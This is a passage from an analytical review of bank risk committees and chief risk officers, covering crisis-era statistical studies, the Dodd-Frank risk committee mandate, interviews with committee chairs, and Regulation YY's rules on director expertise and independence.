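None of this helps a CRO who has not heard about the plan. The second reporting line may even make CROs less likely to hear of such plans, since business heads may tell them less if they expect everything to reach the board. Requiring the CRO's approval before a large deal closes would be a better remedy, because business heads would have to bring the deal to the CRO.

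Competition can weaken all these protections. Bouvard and Lee (2016), in *Risk Management Failures*, model firms that race each other for trades, where a firm that takes time to check risk can lose the deal. Each firm may sensibly abandon its checks, even though all the firms would be better off if everyone kept checking. Lehman's managers gave much the same reason for disregarding their ceiling on deal size. This supports a rule that binds every bank, since a single cautious board would lose business to its rivals.

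### What the data could show

If directors' main problem is that they cannot judge the figures, risk committees should help most at banks with complicated trading businesses and least at simple lenders. Banks with these committees should also see losses exceed their own estimates less often. Adams and Ferreira's friendly-board model implies that more board independence helps up to a point and can then do harm, especially where the chief executive values control highly and directors have few other sources of information. They accept that it would be difficult to test how much managers share with their boards.

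A strong committee that is loyal to shareholders should remove risks with poor returns for the bank, but it may not make failure much less likely, particularly at banks with little equity. If a CRO's ability to restrain executives depends on power, the officer's pay, rank and access to directors should matter more than the creation of the post. The officer's influence should also weaken in booms, when traders' bonuses are largest.

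A fall in measured risk is an incomplete test of whether a risk committee or officer is effective. A bank that refused every risky loan would have low measured risk but would serve its borrowers and shareholders poorly. Stulz (2014), in *Governance, Risk Management, and Risk-Taking in Banks*, points out that for shareholders, better risk management cannot simply mean less risk. A good committee may even raise measured risk at first by making managers mark down securities they had been carrying at full price.

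Results from calm years can also mislead researchers. A bank that repeated Armour and Gordon's risky strategy every year would have a 59 percent chance of surviving for five years, and during those years it could report higher profits than a cautious rival. Researchers therefore also need to examine what banks earned relative to the risks they took, how they performed in bad years, and whether managers changed particular plans after the committee or the CRO objected.

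## Statistical comparisons of banks before and during the 2008 crisis

Before 2010 no US statute required a bank to have a risk committee or a CRO, so banks differed widely in how they organized risk management. Researchers could therefore compare those arrangements with how each bank fared in the crisis. Their results seem to disagree. Some studies found smaller losses at banks with stronger or more independent risk functions, but another found that banks that appointed a CRO went on to hold more of the riskiest derivatives.

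### An index of the risk function's strength

Ellul and Yerramilli went through the public filings of 72 listed bank holding companies, which together held 78 percent of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009 they recorded six things about each bank:

- whether it had a CRO, or an equivalent officer responsible for risk across the company
- whether that person was an executive officer
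- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- the CRO's pay, leaving out shares and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's total pay
- whether at least one independent director on the committee overseeing risk had experience in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average for all the banks that year

They combined the six items into one score with principal component analysis, which gives most weight to items that tend to rise and fall together. This meant they did not have to decide themselves how much a seat among the executives should count relative to an extra committee meeting.

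All of the banks had a CRO by 2008, up from 40 percent in 1994, so the title did little to distinguish them by the time of the crisis. The CRO's rank and pay varied much more. The CRO was among the five best-paid executives at 11 percent of the banks in 1994 and at 44 percent in 2009. In about 69 percent of the yearly observations, no independent member of the committee had financial experience.

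The pay figure is less reliable than it looks because most of its values are estimates. Companies must publish pay only for their five best-paid executives, and the CRO was one of them in about a fifth of the observations. For the rest, Ellul and Yerramilli usually assumed that the CRO earned slightly less than the fifth-best-paid executive, which probably overstates the pay of many junior CROs. They argue that this assumption makes a link between the index and risk harder to find, and their results became stronger when they instead gave banks without a CRO a pay figure of zero.

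Their main measure of risk was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year, about 12 or 13 days. The average across all banks and years was 4.7 percent.

Banks with a higher score in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, a smaller share of bad loans, higher profits and better stock returns. A score one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance between a bank and the average) went with 10.6 percent lower tail risk, a 42 percent higher annual stock return and an 89 percent higher return on assets. The 89 percent figure is relative to average profitability in two years when banks earned little, so a modest difference in profit becomes a large percentage. Ellul and Yerramilli urge caution about all three figures because the comparison could not account for unmeasured differences between banks.

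A longer comparison, covering 1995 to 2010, gave smaller and more believable figures. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index than other banks had 5.4 percent lower tail risk, which would reduce the average loss on a bad day from 4.7 percent to about 4.4 percent. When each bank was compared with itself in other years, the same difference in score was associated with 13.2 percent lower tail risk, which would reduce the loss to about 4.1 percent. Reductions of this size are useful but would hardly be enough to rescue a bank that is heading for failure.

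Higher-scoring banks were also more profitable over the longer period, with a return on assets about 16 percent above the average of 1.07 percent. They earned this profit with smaller losses on bad days, which suggests that they avoided poorly rewarded risks. Their share prices did better only in the crisis years, so in ordinary years a chief executive who watched the share price had little reason to build a strong risk function.

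When Ellul and Yerramilli tested the CRO and committee parts of the index separately, the crisis results for bad loans, tail risk and stock returns came mainly from the committee's experience and how often it met, while higher profits were linked mainly to the CRO's relative pay. Over the longer period, only the CRO's pay had a significant link with tail risk across banks, and neither part did when they compared each bank with itself over time. The combined index is therefore better evidence for a strong risk function as a whole than for any single part of it.

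### To whom the chief risk officer reported

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) looked at the CRO's reporting line. It started with 372 US banks, many much smaller than those in the index study. Only 49 had a CRO on the executive board, the paper's term for the group of top managers.

The researchers found details of the reporting line for 85 of the larger banks. Smaller banks rarely published them, and none of another 25 banks checked at random had the full information. For each bank, they recorded its arrangements in 2006, its stock return from July 2007 to December 2008, and its total profits over 2007 and 2008 relative to its equity at the end of 2006.

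Banks whose CRO reported directly to the board lost significantly less on both measures. Banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive did significantly worse than the others. Most of the other risk governance features that Aebi and colleagues recorded had no significant link with performance, including a dedicated risk committee, the number of times it met, and a CRO on the executive board.

They favour a conflict of interest as the explanation. A chief executive who wants growth may do well in good years by overriding a cautious CRO, but the bank then does worse in a crisis. They also point out that a strong CRO can reduce profits in a boom. Banks were earning returns on equity of around 30 percent before 2007, and one that took less risk would have had to explain lower profits to its investors.

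This result only partly supports Regulation YY, because the regulation requires both reporting lines, while the banks that did best in this study had a CRO who reported to the board alone. Directors who ask the CRO to report to them may also be more interested in risk than other directors, and might have kept the bank out of subprime mortgages under any reporting line.

### Boards that served shareholders

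General measures of good governance did not predict smaller losses, and some predicted larger ones. In *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis*, Beltratti and Stulz (2012) summarized their comparison of large banks around the world over the same 18 months. They rated 98 banks using the Corporate Governance Quotient, a commercial score that is higher when a board's arrangements favour shareholders. Banks with more shareholder-friendly boards had significantly worse stock returns. The published article, *The Credit Crisis around the Globe* (2012), reports that these banks also cut their lending more during the crisis.

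In slides for a talk, Stulz (2012) reported that these banks were closer to default than other banks in 2006, before the crisis, measured by how far a bank's assets would have to fall before it could not pay its debts. He asked why, in that case, Dodd-Frank had included governance measures at all.

Beltratti and Stulz suggest that boards pushed managers to take risks that looked good for shareholders at the time but turned out badly. Another reading, less favorable to the boards, is that the risks suited shareholders because others would bear part of the loss, as with the risky plan in the earlier example. Stock returns cannot show which reading is correct.

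A poor stock return can also reflect a decision that made a bank safer. Aebi and colleagues describe a study by Erkens, Hung and Matos of 296 financial firms in 30 countries, which also found worse crisis returns at firms with more independent boards, partly because these firms raised more new equity during the crisis. New equity gives creditors more protection but dilutes existing shareholders, so a supervisor might approve of a decision that lowered the stock return.

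The evidence on boards in general is mixed. Aebi and colleagues also describe a study by Cornett and colleagues of about 300 listed US banks, which found that those with more independent boards did better in the crisis. None of these measures is strong evidence about risk committees in particular, because a bank can score well for shareholder rights without having one. Whether directors understand banking is also separate from whose interests they serve.

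### Chief risk officers and the new derivatives

In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, the sociologists Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) examined why American banks' holdings of new and complex derivatives rose sharply after regulators had tried to curb risk and many banks had appointed CROs. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a share price or whether a borrower defaults. According to the University of Toronto, the study covered the 157 largest banks between 1995 and 2010 and found that those with a CRO made substantially more use of over-the-counter options, swaps and credit derivatives. Banks agree over-the-counter contracts privately with another party, which may fail to pay or may be the only party willing to cancel the deal.

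The same banks did not make more use of futures and forwards, which are older and simpler. If banks with CROs had been expanding all their trading, their holdings of these should have risen too.

Pernell and colleagues propose that the CROs themselves favoured the new contracts. Risk managers had gained influence during the banking troubles of the 1980s and lost it in the boom of the 1990s, when few people feared a disaster. They responded by presenting themselves as able to raise profits, and aimed to maximize "risk-adjusted return", which is profit relative to the risk taken to earn it. By the time laws such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave banks a reason to promote them, they already saw derivatives as a good way to pursue that aim.

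A CRO who tries to maximize risk-adjusted return can lead a bank to take more risk if its models underestimate possible losses. Suppose an ordinary lending business earns $1 million a year and needs $10 million of capital to cover its possible losses, a return of 10 percent. A derivatives desk earns $1.6 million a year and, according to the bank's model, needs $8 million of capital, a return of 20 percent. The CRO will want more derivatives. If the desk actually needs $20 million, its return is only 8 percent, and the CRO has expanded the worse business. This error is most likely with new products, which have no record of bad years.

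The CRO may also come to treat spare room under a limit as waste. In an American Sociological Association account carried by Newswise (2017), Pernell explains that CROs thought the usual margin for error did nothing for shareholders, and that they promoted derivatives as a way to raise risk to the limit. Such a CRO could enforce every limit and still leave the bank with no room for a mistake.

The second explanation is that appointing a CRO made other managers less careful. Psychologists use the term "moral licensing" for people's tendency to allow themselves to behave worse after doing something good. Pernell and colleagues suggest that appointing a CRO had a similar effect across a whole bank, which they call "organizational licensing". Trading desk managers had previously policed their own risks to some extent, but they relaxed once a senior officer had that job. On this account, even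 a cautious CRO could leave a bank worse off if the CRO's office stopped fewer bad trades than the desk managers had stopped before.

The rise in derivatives fits both explanations and does not show how much each contributed. Evidence on risk officers' aims gives the first explanation some support, though not for every bank. *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, a study of risk officers in banking, found that some risk teams sought an expert voice in the main business decisions, while others wanted to build risk into how the bank measured performance. The second group is closer to the officers whom Pernell and colleagues describe. Canada is harder for their argument to explain, because many Canadian banks appointed CROs before the crisis without getting into nearly as much trouble with derivatives. Pernell calls this a puzzle. Canadian CROs may have had different aims, or their chief executives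 and investors may have kept them under better control.

### Do the findings conflict?

| Study | Banks | What the researchers compared | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellul and Yerramilli | 72 US holding companies, 1995–2010 | Strength of the risk function | Stronger function, smaller losses on the worst days and higher profits |
| Aebi and colleagues | 85 US banks with data on reporting lines, 2007–2008 | CRO's reporting line | Better returns where the CRO reported to the board, worse where to the chief executive |
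| Beltratti and Stulz | 98 large banks worldwide, 2007–2008 | How far the board's arrangements favoured shareholders | More shareholder-friendly boards, worse returns |
| Pernell and colleagues | 157 US banks, 1995–2010 | Whether the bank had a CRO | More new derivatives, no more of the traditional kind |

The easiest way to reconcile the first and last rows is that a CRO needs real power, not just the title, to restrain anybody. This explanation has some support. Pernell and colleagues looked at whether a bank had a CRO, while most of the index concerns the officer's standing and the committee above the officer. Ellul and Yerramilli also cite research on mortgage lenders by Keys and colleagues, who found fewer defaults where the risk manager received a larger share of the top executives' pay.

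But the CROs in the derivatives study were not all figureheads. In Pernell's account, banks moved their risk experts into the top ranks and gave them "a lot more power". That power helps only if the officer wants to use it for restraint. A well-paid, senior CRO who believes in the new derivatives might promote them more effectively than a junior one. The index does not measure what the officer wants. It also leaves out shares and options, so two CROs with the same salary get the same score for pay even if one could gain far more from the bank taking more risk.

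The studies also measure different outcomes. Large derivatives holdings do not necessarily lead to large losses, because banks use some contracts to offset risks they already have. Credit derivatives at JPMorgan Chase grew sharply after it promoted a CRO in 2002, yet the bank was still known for controlling risk well in late 2007. Pernell and colleagues show that CROs did not hold back the spread of the riskiest contracts, but not that banks with CROs lost more money as a result.

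Ellul and Yerramilli reported in their 2010 working paper that banks with strong risk functions traded fewer derivatives during the crisis and held fewer of the riskier mortgage securities. In the later version, neither result was statistically significant once they accounted for the very largest banks holding disproportionately more of both. The index therefore gives no firm evidence that strong risk functions kept banks out of the markets that caused the damage. Banks with strong risk functions may have done better because of which contracts they bought, how early they sold, or how they lent.

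### Careful banks may choose strong risk functions

All these comparisons are subject to self-selection, because the banks chose their own arrangements. Suppose a new chief executive thinks house prices are too high. She sells the bank's mortgage securities, promotes the CRO and recruits a retired banker to the risk committee. Two years later the bank survives a crash that ruins its rivals. A statistical comparison would make the CRO and the committee look responsible, even though the bank survived because she sold the securities.

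Selection can also work the other way, because a bank that plans to take large risks has more need of a strong risk function. Ellul and Yerramilli found higher scores at banks with less capital, larger derivatives trading businesses and chief executives whose pay rewarded swings in the share price. If these banks were riskier to begin with, a simple comparison would understate what their risk functions achieved. The same pattern weakens the case against CROs in the derivatives study, since a bank might appoint a CRO before expanding into credit derivatives.

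Ellul and Yerramilli used the Russian financial crisis of 1998 to find out which kind of selection was more common. Banks that adjust their controls to their risks should have strengthened those controls after a bad shock. The banks with the highest tail risk in 1998 did not strengthen theirs more than other banks did, and they had weaker risk functions in the following decade. This suggests that some banks have a lasting preference for risk and keep their controls weak accordingly. That kind of selection would make risk functions look more effective than they are.

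The researchers tried several ways to remove that effect. They used each bank's score from the year before, so that a good year could not raise the score. They also compared each bank with itself over time, which removed the effect of any constant trait, such as a permanently cautious culture. Tail risk was still lower after years with a higher score. This comparison does not account for a bank that became more cautious and strengthened its risk function at the same time, like the one in the example.

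For that, they needed a factor that changed a bank's risk function without reflecting the bank's own attitude to risk. They sorted banks into ten groups by size in 1998 and calculated, for each bank, the average rise in the index between 1998 and 2000 among the others in its group. They used this average to predict the bank's later score, reasoning that its peers' reforms should influence its own but have little connection to its appetite for risk. Banks with higher predicted scores again had lower tail risk and did better in the crisis.

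This test is ingenious but not conclusive. It relies mainly on differences between size groups, so anything else that affected large and small banks differently after 1998 could produce the same result. One possibility is the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which removed some barriers between commercial banking and other financial business. The researchers controlled for size, but could not control for everything associated with it. Another test, which accounted for each bank's past tail risk, also supported their conclusion. However, its built-in check for invalid assumptions gave a p-value of 1, which often means the check was too weak to detect a problem.

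Ellul and Yerramilli claim only that changes in banks' attitudes to risk cannot explain all of their result, and accept that the two explanations are hard to separate. Aebi and colleagues had no comparable test. They measured reporting lines before the crisis, so the losses could not have caused the reporting lines, but they said they knew of no valid way to rule out hidden differences between the banks. The index and reporting-line studies also rest heavily on one crisis. Because most banks suffered from the same fall in house prices, dozens of banks provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. A better test needs banks that had to adopt a committee or a CRO whatever their managers wanted, so researchers later turned to the Dodd-Frank mandate.

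## The Dodd-Frank mandate: natural experiments and interviews with committee chairs

When the Dodd-Frank Act became law in July 2010, some large American banks already had a risk committee. The others had about five years to create one. Economists call this a natural experiment because an outside event, rather than the banks' own choice, determines which banks change.

One way researchers can use such a law is to run a difference-in-differences test, which compares the change in risk at banks that had to create a committee with the change at banks that already had one. If risk fell by 5 percent at the first group and 3 percent at the second, the new committees may explain the extra 2 percentage points. The other 3 points reflect whatever was happening to all banks. The test assumes that risk would have changed by the same amount in both groups if Congress had done nothing.

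In a regression discontinuity test, researchers compare banks just above and just below the size threshold. A bank with $9.9 billion in assets probably resembles one with $10.1 billion in most ways, but under the original rule only the larger one needed a committee. If risk drops abruptly at $10 billion, the law is a likely cause. Few banks are that close to the threshold, so researchers have to include banks further from it, which are less alike.

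### Banks that had to change and banks that did not

In *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024), Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues used both tests and found no evidence that either the committee or the CRO affected bank risk. Their 2019 working paper, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, gives the details for 2005 to 2015.

The study covered 94 listed bank holding companies that had at least $3 billion in assets in some year of the period. Fifty-two of them had more than $10 billion both when the Act passed and in mid-2014, the date that determined which banks had to comply. Thirty-eight of the 52 already had a risk committee in 2010, and 14 did not. Of the 23 banks above $50 billion at both dates, 19 had a CRO and only four did not.

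The researchers counted executives as CROs only if their title contained the word "risk". Ellul and Yerramilli had also counted chief credit, lending and compliance officers with company-wide responsibility, which helps explain why they found a CRO at every bank by 2008.

All 52 banks faced the same large-bank provisions of Dodd-Frank, whether or not they already had a committee. If those provisions affected both groups equally, the comparison cancels out their effects. The researchers also excluded the years when a bank was preparing to comply. For a bank that created its committee in 2012, they compared the years up to 2010 with the years from 2013 on.

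A bank can have a risk committee that does not meet the legal standard, so the study ran each test twice, once counting any risk committee and once counting only those that were separate from other committees, had an independent chair and met at least quarterly. Company filings did not show whether members understood risk, so neither version tests the requirement for expertise.

### What happened to risk

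Their main measure was volatility, the standard deviation of a bank's daily stock returns over a year. The averages below are not adjusted for other differences between the banks.

| Banks above $10 billion | Volatility before | Volatility after | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already had a committee | 2.9% | 1.6% | −1.3 |
| Had to create one | 2.6% | 1.7% | −0.9 |

Volatility fell by 0.4 points less at the banks that had to create a committee, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap shrank to about 0.1 points after the researchers accounted for size, profits, capital and other features. When they counted only committees that met the three requirements, volatility fell more at the banks that had to create one, but the difference was still not statistically significant.

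Volatility moved similarly in the two groups before the crisis, but during the crisis it rose more at the banks that already had committees. It then fell more at those banks partly because it was returning to normal, which would make the comparison understate any benefit from the new committees at the other banks. The researchers repeated the test without 2008 and 2009 and still found no effect on volatility.

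They found no significant effect on tail risk or derivatives trading either. The exception was Moody's estimate of a bank's chance of defaulting within a year, which averaged 0.6 percent. It fell by about 0.2 percentage points more at banks that had to create a committee meeting the three requirements than at other banks. The working paper's conclusion dismisses this result because it "disappears" without the crisis years. But in the paper's table, the estimate without those years is about the same size, and it is clearly significant when any risk committee counts, not just one that meets the three requirements. The test at the $10 billion threshold did not confirm the result, so it is weak evidence in the committees' favour.

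The CRO results do not show that appointing a CRO made banks riskier. Adjusted volatility was 0.4 points higher than expected at the banks that had to appoint one, an increase of 23 percent relative to the typical bank, but this estimate depends on four banks. Their volatility actually halved, from 2.5 to 1.3 percent. The estimate shows an increase only because volatility fell even further, from 3.2 to 1.7 percent, at banks that already had a CRO. Without the crisis years, the effect vanished.

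For the threshold test, the researchers compared banks with $3 billion to $17 billion in assets in the years after the Act. They found no jump in volatility at $10 billion, but they had only about 70 annual observations. Other requirements, such as annual stress tests, also began at $10 billion, so even a clear jump would have been hard to attribute to the committee.

The threshold test was not possible for the CRO, because it required banks with close to $50 billion in assets that had no CRO when the Act passed, and most banks of that size already had one. Only two usable banks had between $30 billion and $50 billion, and only one had between $50 billion and $70 billion.

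The published article extends the data to 2018 and adds bad loans as a measure of risk. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions*, on CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports the results of 120 versions of the tests. A new committee or CRO was associated with significantly lower risk in 3 percent of them and significantly higher risk in 14 percent. The other 83 percent showed no significant effect. Many of the versions reuse the same banks and similar measures, so they are not 120 independent pieces of evidence.

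### The general fall in risk after the Act

Volatility fell at both groups of banks after 2010, which the 2019 working paper describes as strong evidence that risk fell after the Act passed. Much of the fall reflects the end of the crisis. Adjusted volatility was 1.1 percentage points lower after 2010, but only 0.2 points lower when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009. They acknowledge that the crisis may account for part of the fall.

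Other parts of Dodd-Frank may explain some of the remaining fall in volatility, including stress tests and the Volcker rule, which restricts banks' trading for their own profit. Comparing all banks before and after 2010 cannot separate the effects of these changes from one another or from those of calmer markets. But volatility fell at least as much at banks that already had a risk committee, which suggests that the committee was not the main cause.

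The word "risk" appeared an average of 170 times in a bank's proxy statement (the document sent to shareholders before the annual meeting) in 2005 and 322 times in 2015. But the increase was no larger at banks that had to create a committee or appoint a CRO. LeBow College of Business' *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023) concludes that the mandate did not cause the increase.

### How much the missing effect proves

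These results count against a simple argument for the mandate, that requiring a large bank to create a risk committee will make it noticeably safer. They do not show that risk committees are useless.

Only 14 banks created a committee, so the tests could have missed a worthwhile effect. In the 2019 version, tail risk fell by an estimated 0.3 percentage points more at banks that created a committee meeting the three requirements. A rough calculation from the reported figures puts the plausible effect between a rise of 0.5 points and a fall of 1.1 points. Average tail risk was 4.9 percent, so the new committees could have reduced losses on the worst days by a fifth without the test detecting it. For comparison, Ellul and Yerramilli's largest long-run estimate, for a stronger risk function as a whole, was a reduction of 13 percent. In the version that counts any committee, the largest plausible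 reduction is about 8 percent.

The banks without a separate risk committee still had directors who oversaw risk. *Audit Committee Oversight and Bank Financial Reporting Quality* (Chronopoulos, Rempoutsika and Wilson, 2021) identified 23 large banks that had a joint audit and risk committee in 2009. At these banks, the law moved risk oversight from one group of directors to another. The natural experiment therefore tests the value of a separate committee more than the value of having directors oversee risk. The banks with the most to gain from a separate committee may also have set one up before 2010, in which case the law mainly affected banks with the least to gain.

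A greater difficulty is that disasters are rare. A risk committee matters most when it prevents a failure, but Balasubramanyan and colleagues removed every bank that failed or was acquired from their sample. There was also no crisis like that of 2008 between the mandate and 2018. Even if a committee had made its bank much better prepared for such a crisis, the data might show little effect.

Most of their risk measures also depend on share prices, which reflect only what investors know. Before the crisis, investors did not know how much some banks would lose on mortgage securities, so a committee that made its bank sell them in 2006 would hardly have changed the volatility of the bank's shares that year. The measures based on derivatives trading and bad loans do not depend on share prices, but each covers only part of a bank's risk.

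Finally, an average effect of zero can hide opposite effects at different banks. The researchers suggest that some banks may have looked harder at their risks and cut them, while others gained confidence in their controls and took more risk. Alternatively, banks may have given the new committees and officers no power. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* questions whether a bank could easily do that under close supervision.

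Studies of board practices have found more than studies of whether a committee exists. *Risk governance* reports that US bank holding companies whose boards adopted risk appetite practices later performed significantly better. It also links these practices to tail risk. But banks that adopt good practices may also be better managed in other ways, an objection that applies to the studies of the 2008 crisis too.

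### Which banks gain from a committee

Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, ask when a board acting for shareholders would want a risk committee. A committee takes up directors' limited time, and directors who do not sit on it may stop paying attention to its subject. Microsoft's board has no committee for Windows or cloud computing, although both are very valuable. Such a committee would find it hard not to interfere with the managers running those businesses.

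Stulz and colleagues think a risk committee is worth these costs at a large, complex bank, but not at a simple lender whose audit committee already checks arrears and loan losses. The committee is also more valuable at a bank with little capital, because a mistake there is more likely to make the bank fail.

The pattern before Dodd-Frank broadly fits this account. In 2006, 24 of the 61 banks with more than $10 billion in assets had a risk committee. Across banks of all sizes, those with committees were usually larger and more complex, and had less capital relative to their risks. The researchers found only limited support, in one version of their statistical test, for the idea that powerful chief executives had kept committees out. But one committee chair recalled in an interview that a former chief executive had been "quite resistant" to creating one.

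On this account, as in Stulz's earlier work, a good committee should reduce risk that earns too little, but it need not make the bank less risky overall. The researchers measured this with the Sharpe ratio, which is how much more a bank's shares return than a safe investment, divided by the shares' volatility. If the shares earn 5 percentage points more than a safe investment and have a volatility of 20 percent, the ratio is 0.25. If the bank drops some risks that earn too little and volatility falls to 16 percent with no loss of return, the ratio rises to about 0.31.

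Stulz and colleagues first looked at the crisis and found that large banks with a risk committee in 2006 did not have lower risk or fewer bad loans in 2007 and 2008 than those without one, and that their return on assets was lower. Aebi and colleagues also found that a dedicated committee made no clear difference.

They then followed banks above $10 billion from 2003 to 2018 and compared each bank with itself before and after it created a committee. The final version of *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, in the *Journal of Financial and Quantitative Analysis*, treats committees created before 2010 as voluntary and later ones as a response to the law. The significant results were:

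| | Committee created before 2010 | Committee created in 2010 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Having a committee | Lower tail risk, but higher volatility and lower returns | None |
| More risk expertise on the committee | Fewer bad loans and a higher Sharpe ratio | Higher loan losses and higher profits |

Committees formed because of the mandate had no measurable effect on risk, as Balasubramanyan and colleagues also found. The two studies cover many of the same banks and years, so this result adds little independent confirmation.

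The most encouraging result concerns expertise on the voluntary committees. The researchers counted members who had served on another company's risk committee, had been a finance chief or treasurer elsewhere, or had a business or finance master's degree. They left out anyone who also sat on the audit committee. An increase from no such members to half the committee was associated with a fall in bad loans equal to 0.25 percent of assets, which is large compared with the 2006 average of 0.5 percent. But an MBA is weak evidence that somebody understands bank risk, and a board that recruits experts by choice may already be planning to lend more carefully.

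The case for voluntary committees in general is weaker. Banks with voluntary committees had smaller losses on the worst days but more volatile share prices, so whether risk fell depends on the measure. The 2022 working paper found no significant link between voluntary committees and risk. It counted committees created up to the end of 2010 as voluntary, while the final version uses a cutoff of the end of 2009. Because the result differs between versions of the same study, it needs confirmation from other data.

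### What committee chairs say they do

Stulz and colleagues also interviewed committee chairs. In 2017 one of the researchers spoke with 19 chairs of risk committees at listed US financial companies, 14 of them at banks, for an average of more than two hours each. Seventeen were men, and the median chair had served on boards for 16 years. Only one had been a chief risk officer. Nine had retired, and six of the other ten were chief executives of other companies.

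The chairs described regular access to the CRO. All 18 who answered the question said the CRO was their main contact at the company, and 15 dealt with the CRO both in person and by phone. None described a chief executive who blocked access to the risk staff. One chair also met people a level below the senior managers and asked them the same questions, to "see if you get consistent answers".

The researchers used two AI language models to classify the 14 bank transcripts. Wherever the models found evidence either way, the chair or other members spoke to the CRO outside board meetings, without the chief executive, and about more than the agenda. Most committees also held private sessions with the CRO.

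Some banks gave their committees powers that Regulation YY does not require. According to charters from January 2020, Bank of America's committee approved the CRO's appointment and removal, while Huntington Bancshares' committee appointed and removed the CRO and approved the CRO's pay. JPMorgan Chase's CRO reported to both the committee and the chief executive.

This access gives the committee a source of information besides the chief executive, which the friendly-board model suggests it needs. But the CRO is only one person, and *Risk Management at Crunch Time* found that risk officers differ in their aims. A chair who relies mostly on the CRO will tend to hear about the risks the CRO thinks are important.

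The chairs estimated that their committees spent an average of 54 percent of meeting time on regulatory matters, such as preparing for inspections, responding to their findings and overseeing stress tests. At that rate, a committee that met for three hours each quarter would have less than six hours a year for everything else. The burden varied widely and was heaviest at banks subject to stress tests.

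Some of this time still goes to risk oversight. If examiners find that a bank's property valuations are out of date, a committee that spends an hour on the problem is overseeing a real risk. But examiners choose much of the agenda, so new dangers that they have not noticed may have to wait. It is unclear from the interviews how often that happened. The researchers used two language models to classify the transcripts by whether committees had enough time for new issues. Among transcripts with clear evidence, one model classified 38 percent as "yes" and the other 75 percent.

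The committees also gave supervisors a way to influence the bank. Chairs often met their supervisors directly, and one described meeting them once or twice a year to learn which issues they cared about most. Some chairs challenged their supervisors, though the supervisors sometimes prevailed.

### How far to trust the chairs

The chairs' accounts make it hard to believe that every risk committee is a formality. They are better evidence of whom the chairs talked to than of how well the committees worked, because people can usually remember whom they talked to but may not judge their own performance fairly. The chairs rated their confidence that they received the right information at an average of 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, but a chair whose managers were hiding a problem might give the same score.

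They also reported few disagreements with management over risk policy, putting their frequency at 1.7 on a scale where 1 meant never. Managers may have been bringing sensible proposals because they expected questions, as in Landier and colleagues' model of a trader who anticipates a refusal. Or the committees may have asked too little. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher would need the proposals that managers dropped or changed before a meeting, and ideally the CRO's account of the same events.

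The sample may also make the committees look more effective than they were. The researchers started from a list of 203 companies and call the 19 chairs who took part a "convenience sample". A chair whose committee did little had less reason to volunteer for a two-hour interview. The interviews also took place in a calm year, when few chairs would have had to oppose a chief executive over a decision that could cause the bank to fail. The researchers disclose that one of them chairs a bank's board and two others have done consulting work for banks or other financial institutions.

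The chairs talked mostly about access, information and time. Their interviews are good evidence that many committees can learn what is happening inside the bank. The main gap is on restraint, because the interviews are much weaker evidence that executives acted differently as a result.

### Audit committees without the risk work

A separate risk committee may also help by freeing the audit committee to concentrate on the accounts. To test this, Chronopoulos and colleagues compared, over 2007 to 2016, the 23 banks that had a joint audit and risk committee in 2009 with 22 that already had separate ones.

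They looked at loan loss provisions, the amounts a bank deducts from its profits to cover loans it expects to go bad. Managers estimate these losses and can use the estimate to shift profits between years. A bank might set aside too much in a good year and too little in a bad one so that its profits look steady. The researchers predicted each bank's provisions from its bad loans, its lending growth, house prices, unemployment and similar factors. They treated any gap between the predicted and actual provisions, in either direction, as the result of managers' discretion.

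After the Act, this gap shrank more at the banks that had to separate their committees, by an additional 0.22 percent of total loans. This effect is very large compared with the average gap of 0.26 percent, and is worth about $257 million at the average bank. Accounts also improved less at banks whose audit committee members were busy with other committees or other companies' boards, which fits the explanation that joint committees had too much to do. The researchers found no effect when they repeated the test with 2008 as the false date of the change, which makes it less likely that an older trend explains the result.

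The results call for caution because the researchers counted every year from 2010 as after the change, although banks had until July 2015 to separate their committees. Some of the improvement may therefore have come before a bank's audit committee had given up any work. The years they counted as before the change, 2007 to 2009, were also unusual for loan losses.

The improvement came from banks that had been setting aside more than the model predicted, not less. The researchers considered whether these banks had set aside more because their loans were riskier, and rejected that explanation. More accurate provisions help directors and investors see how a bank is doing, and they leave managers less hidden profit to release in a bad year. But extra provisions also cushion a bank against losses, so a supervisor worried about the next crisis might have preferred the less accurate accounts.

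## Expertise and independence of risk committee directors

A risk committee can only be as good as its members, and Regulation YY leaves banks a wide choice of whom to appoint. Under section 252.33 of the Federal Reserve's rule, at least one member must have experience in identifying, assessing and managing the risks of large, complex financial firms. The chair must be independent, which involves three tests:

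- The chair is not an officer or employee of the bank holding company, and has not been one in the previous three years.
- The chair is not an immediate relative of anyone who is an executive officer of the company or was one in the last three years.
- At a listed company, the chair is independent under Item 407 of the securities regulators' Regulation S-K, which relies on the stock exchange's own definition. An unlisted company must satisfy the Federal Reserve that the chair would meet an exchange's standards.

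The exchanges' independence tests also limit how much money a director can receive from the company. The New York Stock Exchange, for example, does not count a director as independent if they received more than $120,000 from the company in any 12-month period within the last three years, excluding directors' fees and some pension payments.

The chair and the experienced member can be different people, and only the chair has to be independent. A bank could therefore appoint a chair who has never worked in finance and count its chief executive as the experienced member. Few large banks would do this, partly because listed companies generally need a majority of independent directors on the board.

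The rules for audit committees are stricter. Every member of a listed company's audit committee must be independent, and none may accept consulting or advisory fees from the company. The New York Stock Exchange also requires at least three members, all of whom can read financial statements. The committee hires the outside auditor and can hire its own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense. Regulation YY gives a risk committee no similar right, so its members may have to rely on the bank's staff to check the bank's figures. The risk committee rule is stricter about expertise, however, because a large bank must have a risk expert on the committee, while securities law lets a company go without a financial expert on its audit committee if it explains why.

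### What the Federal Reserve considered and dropped

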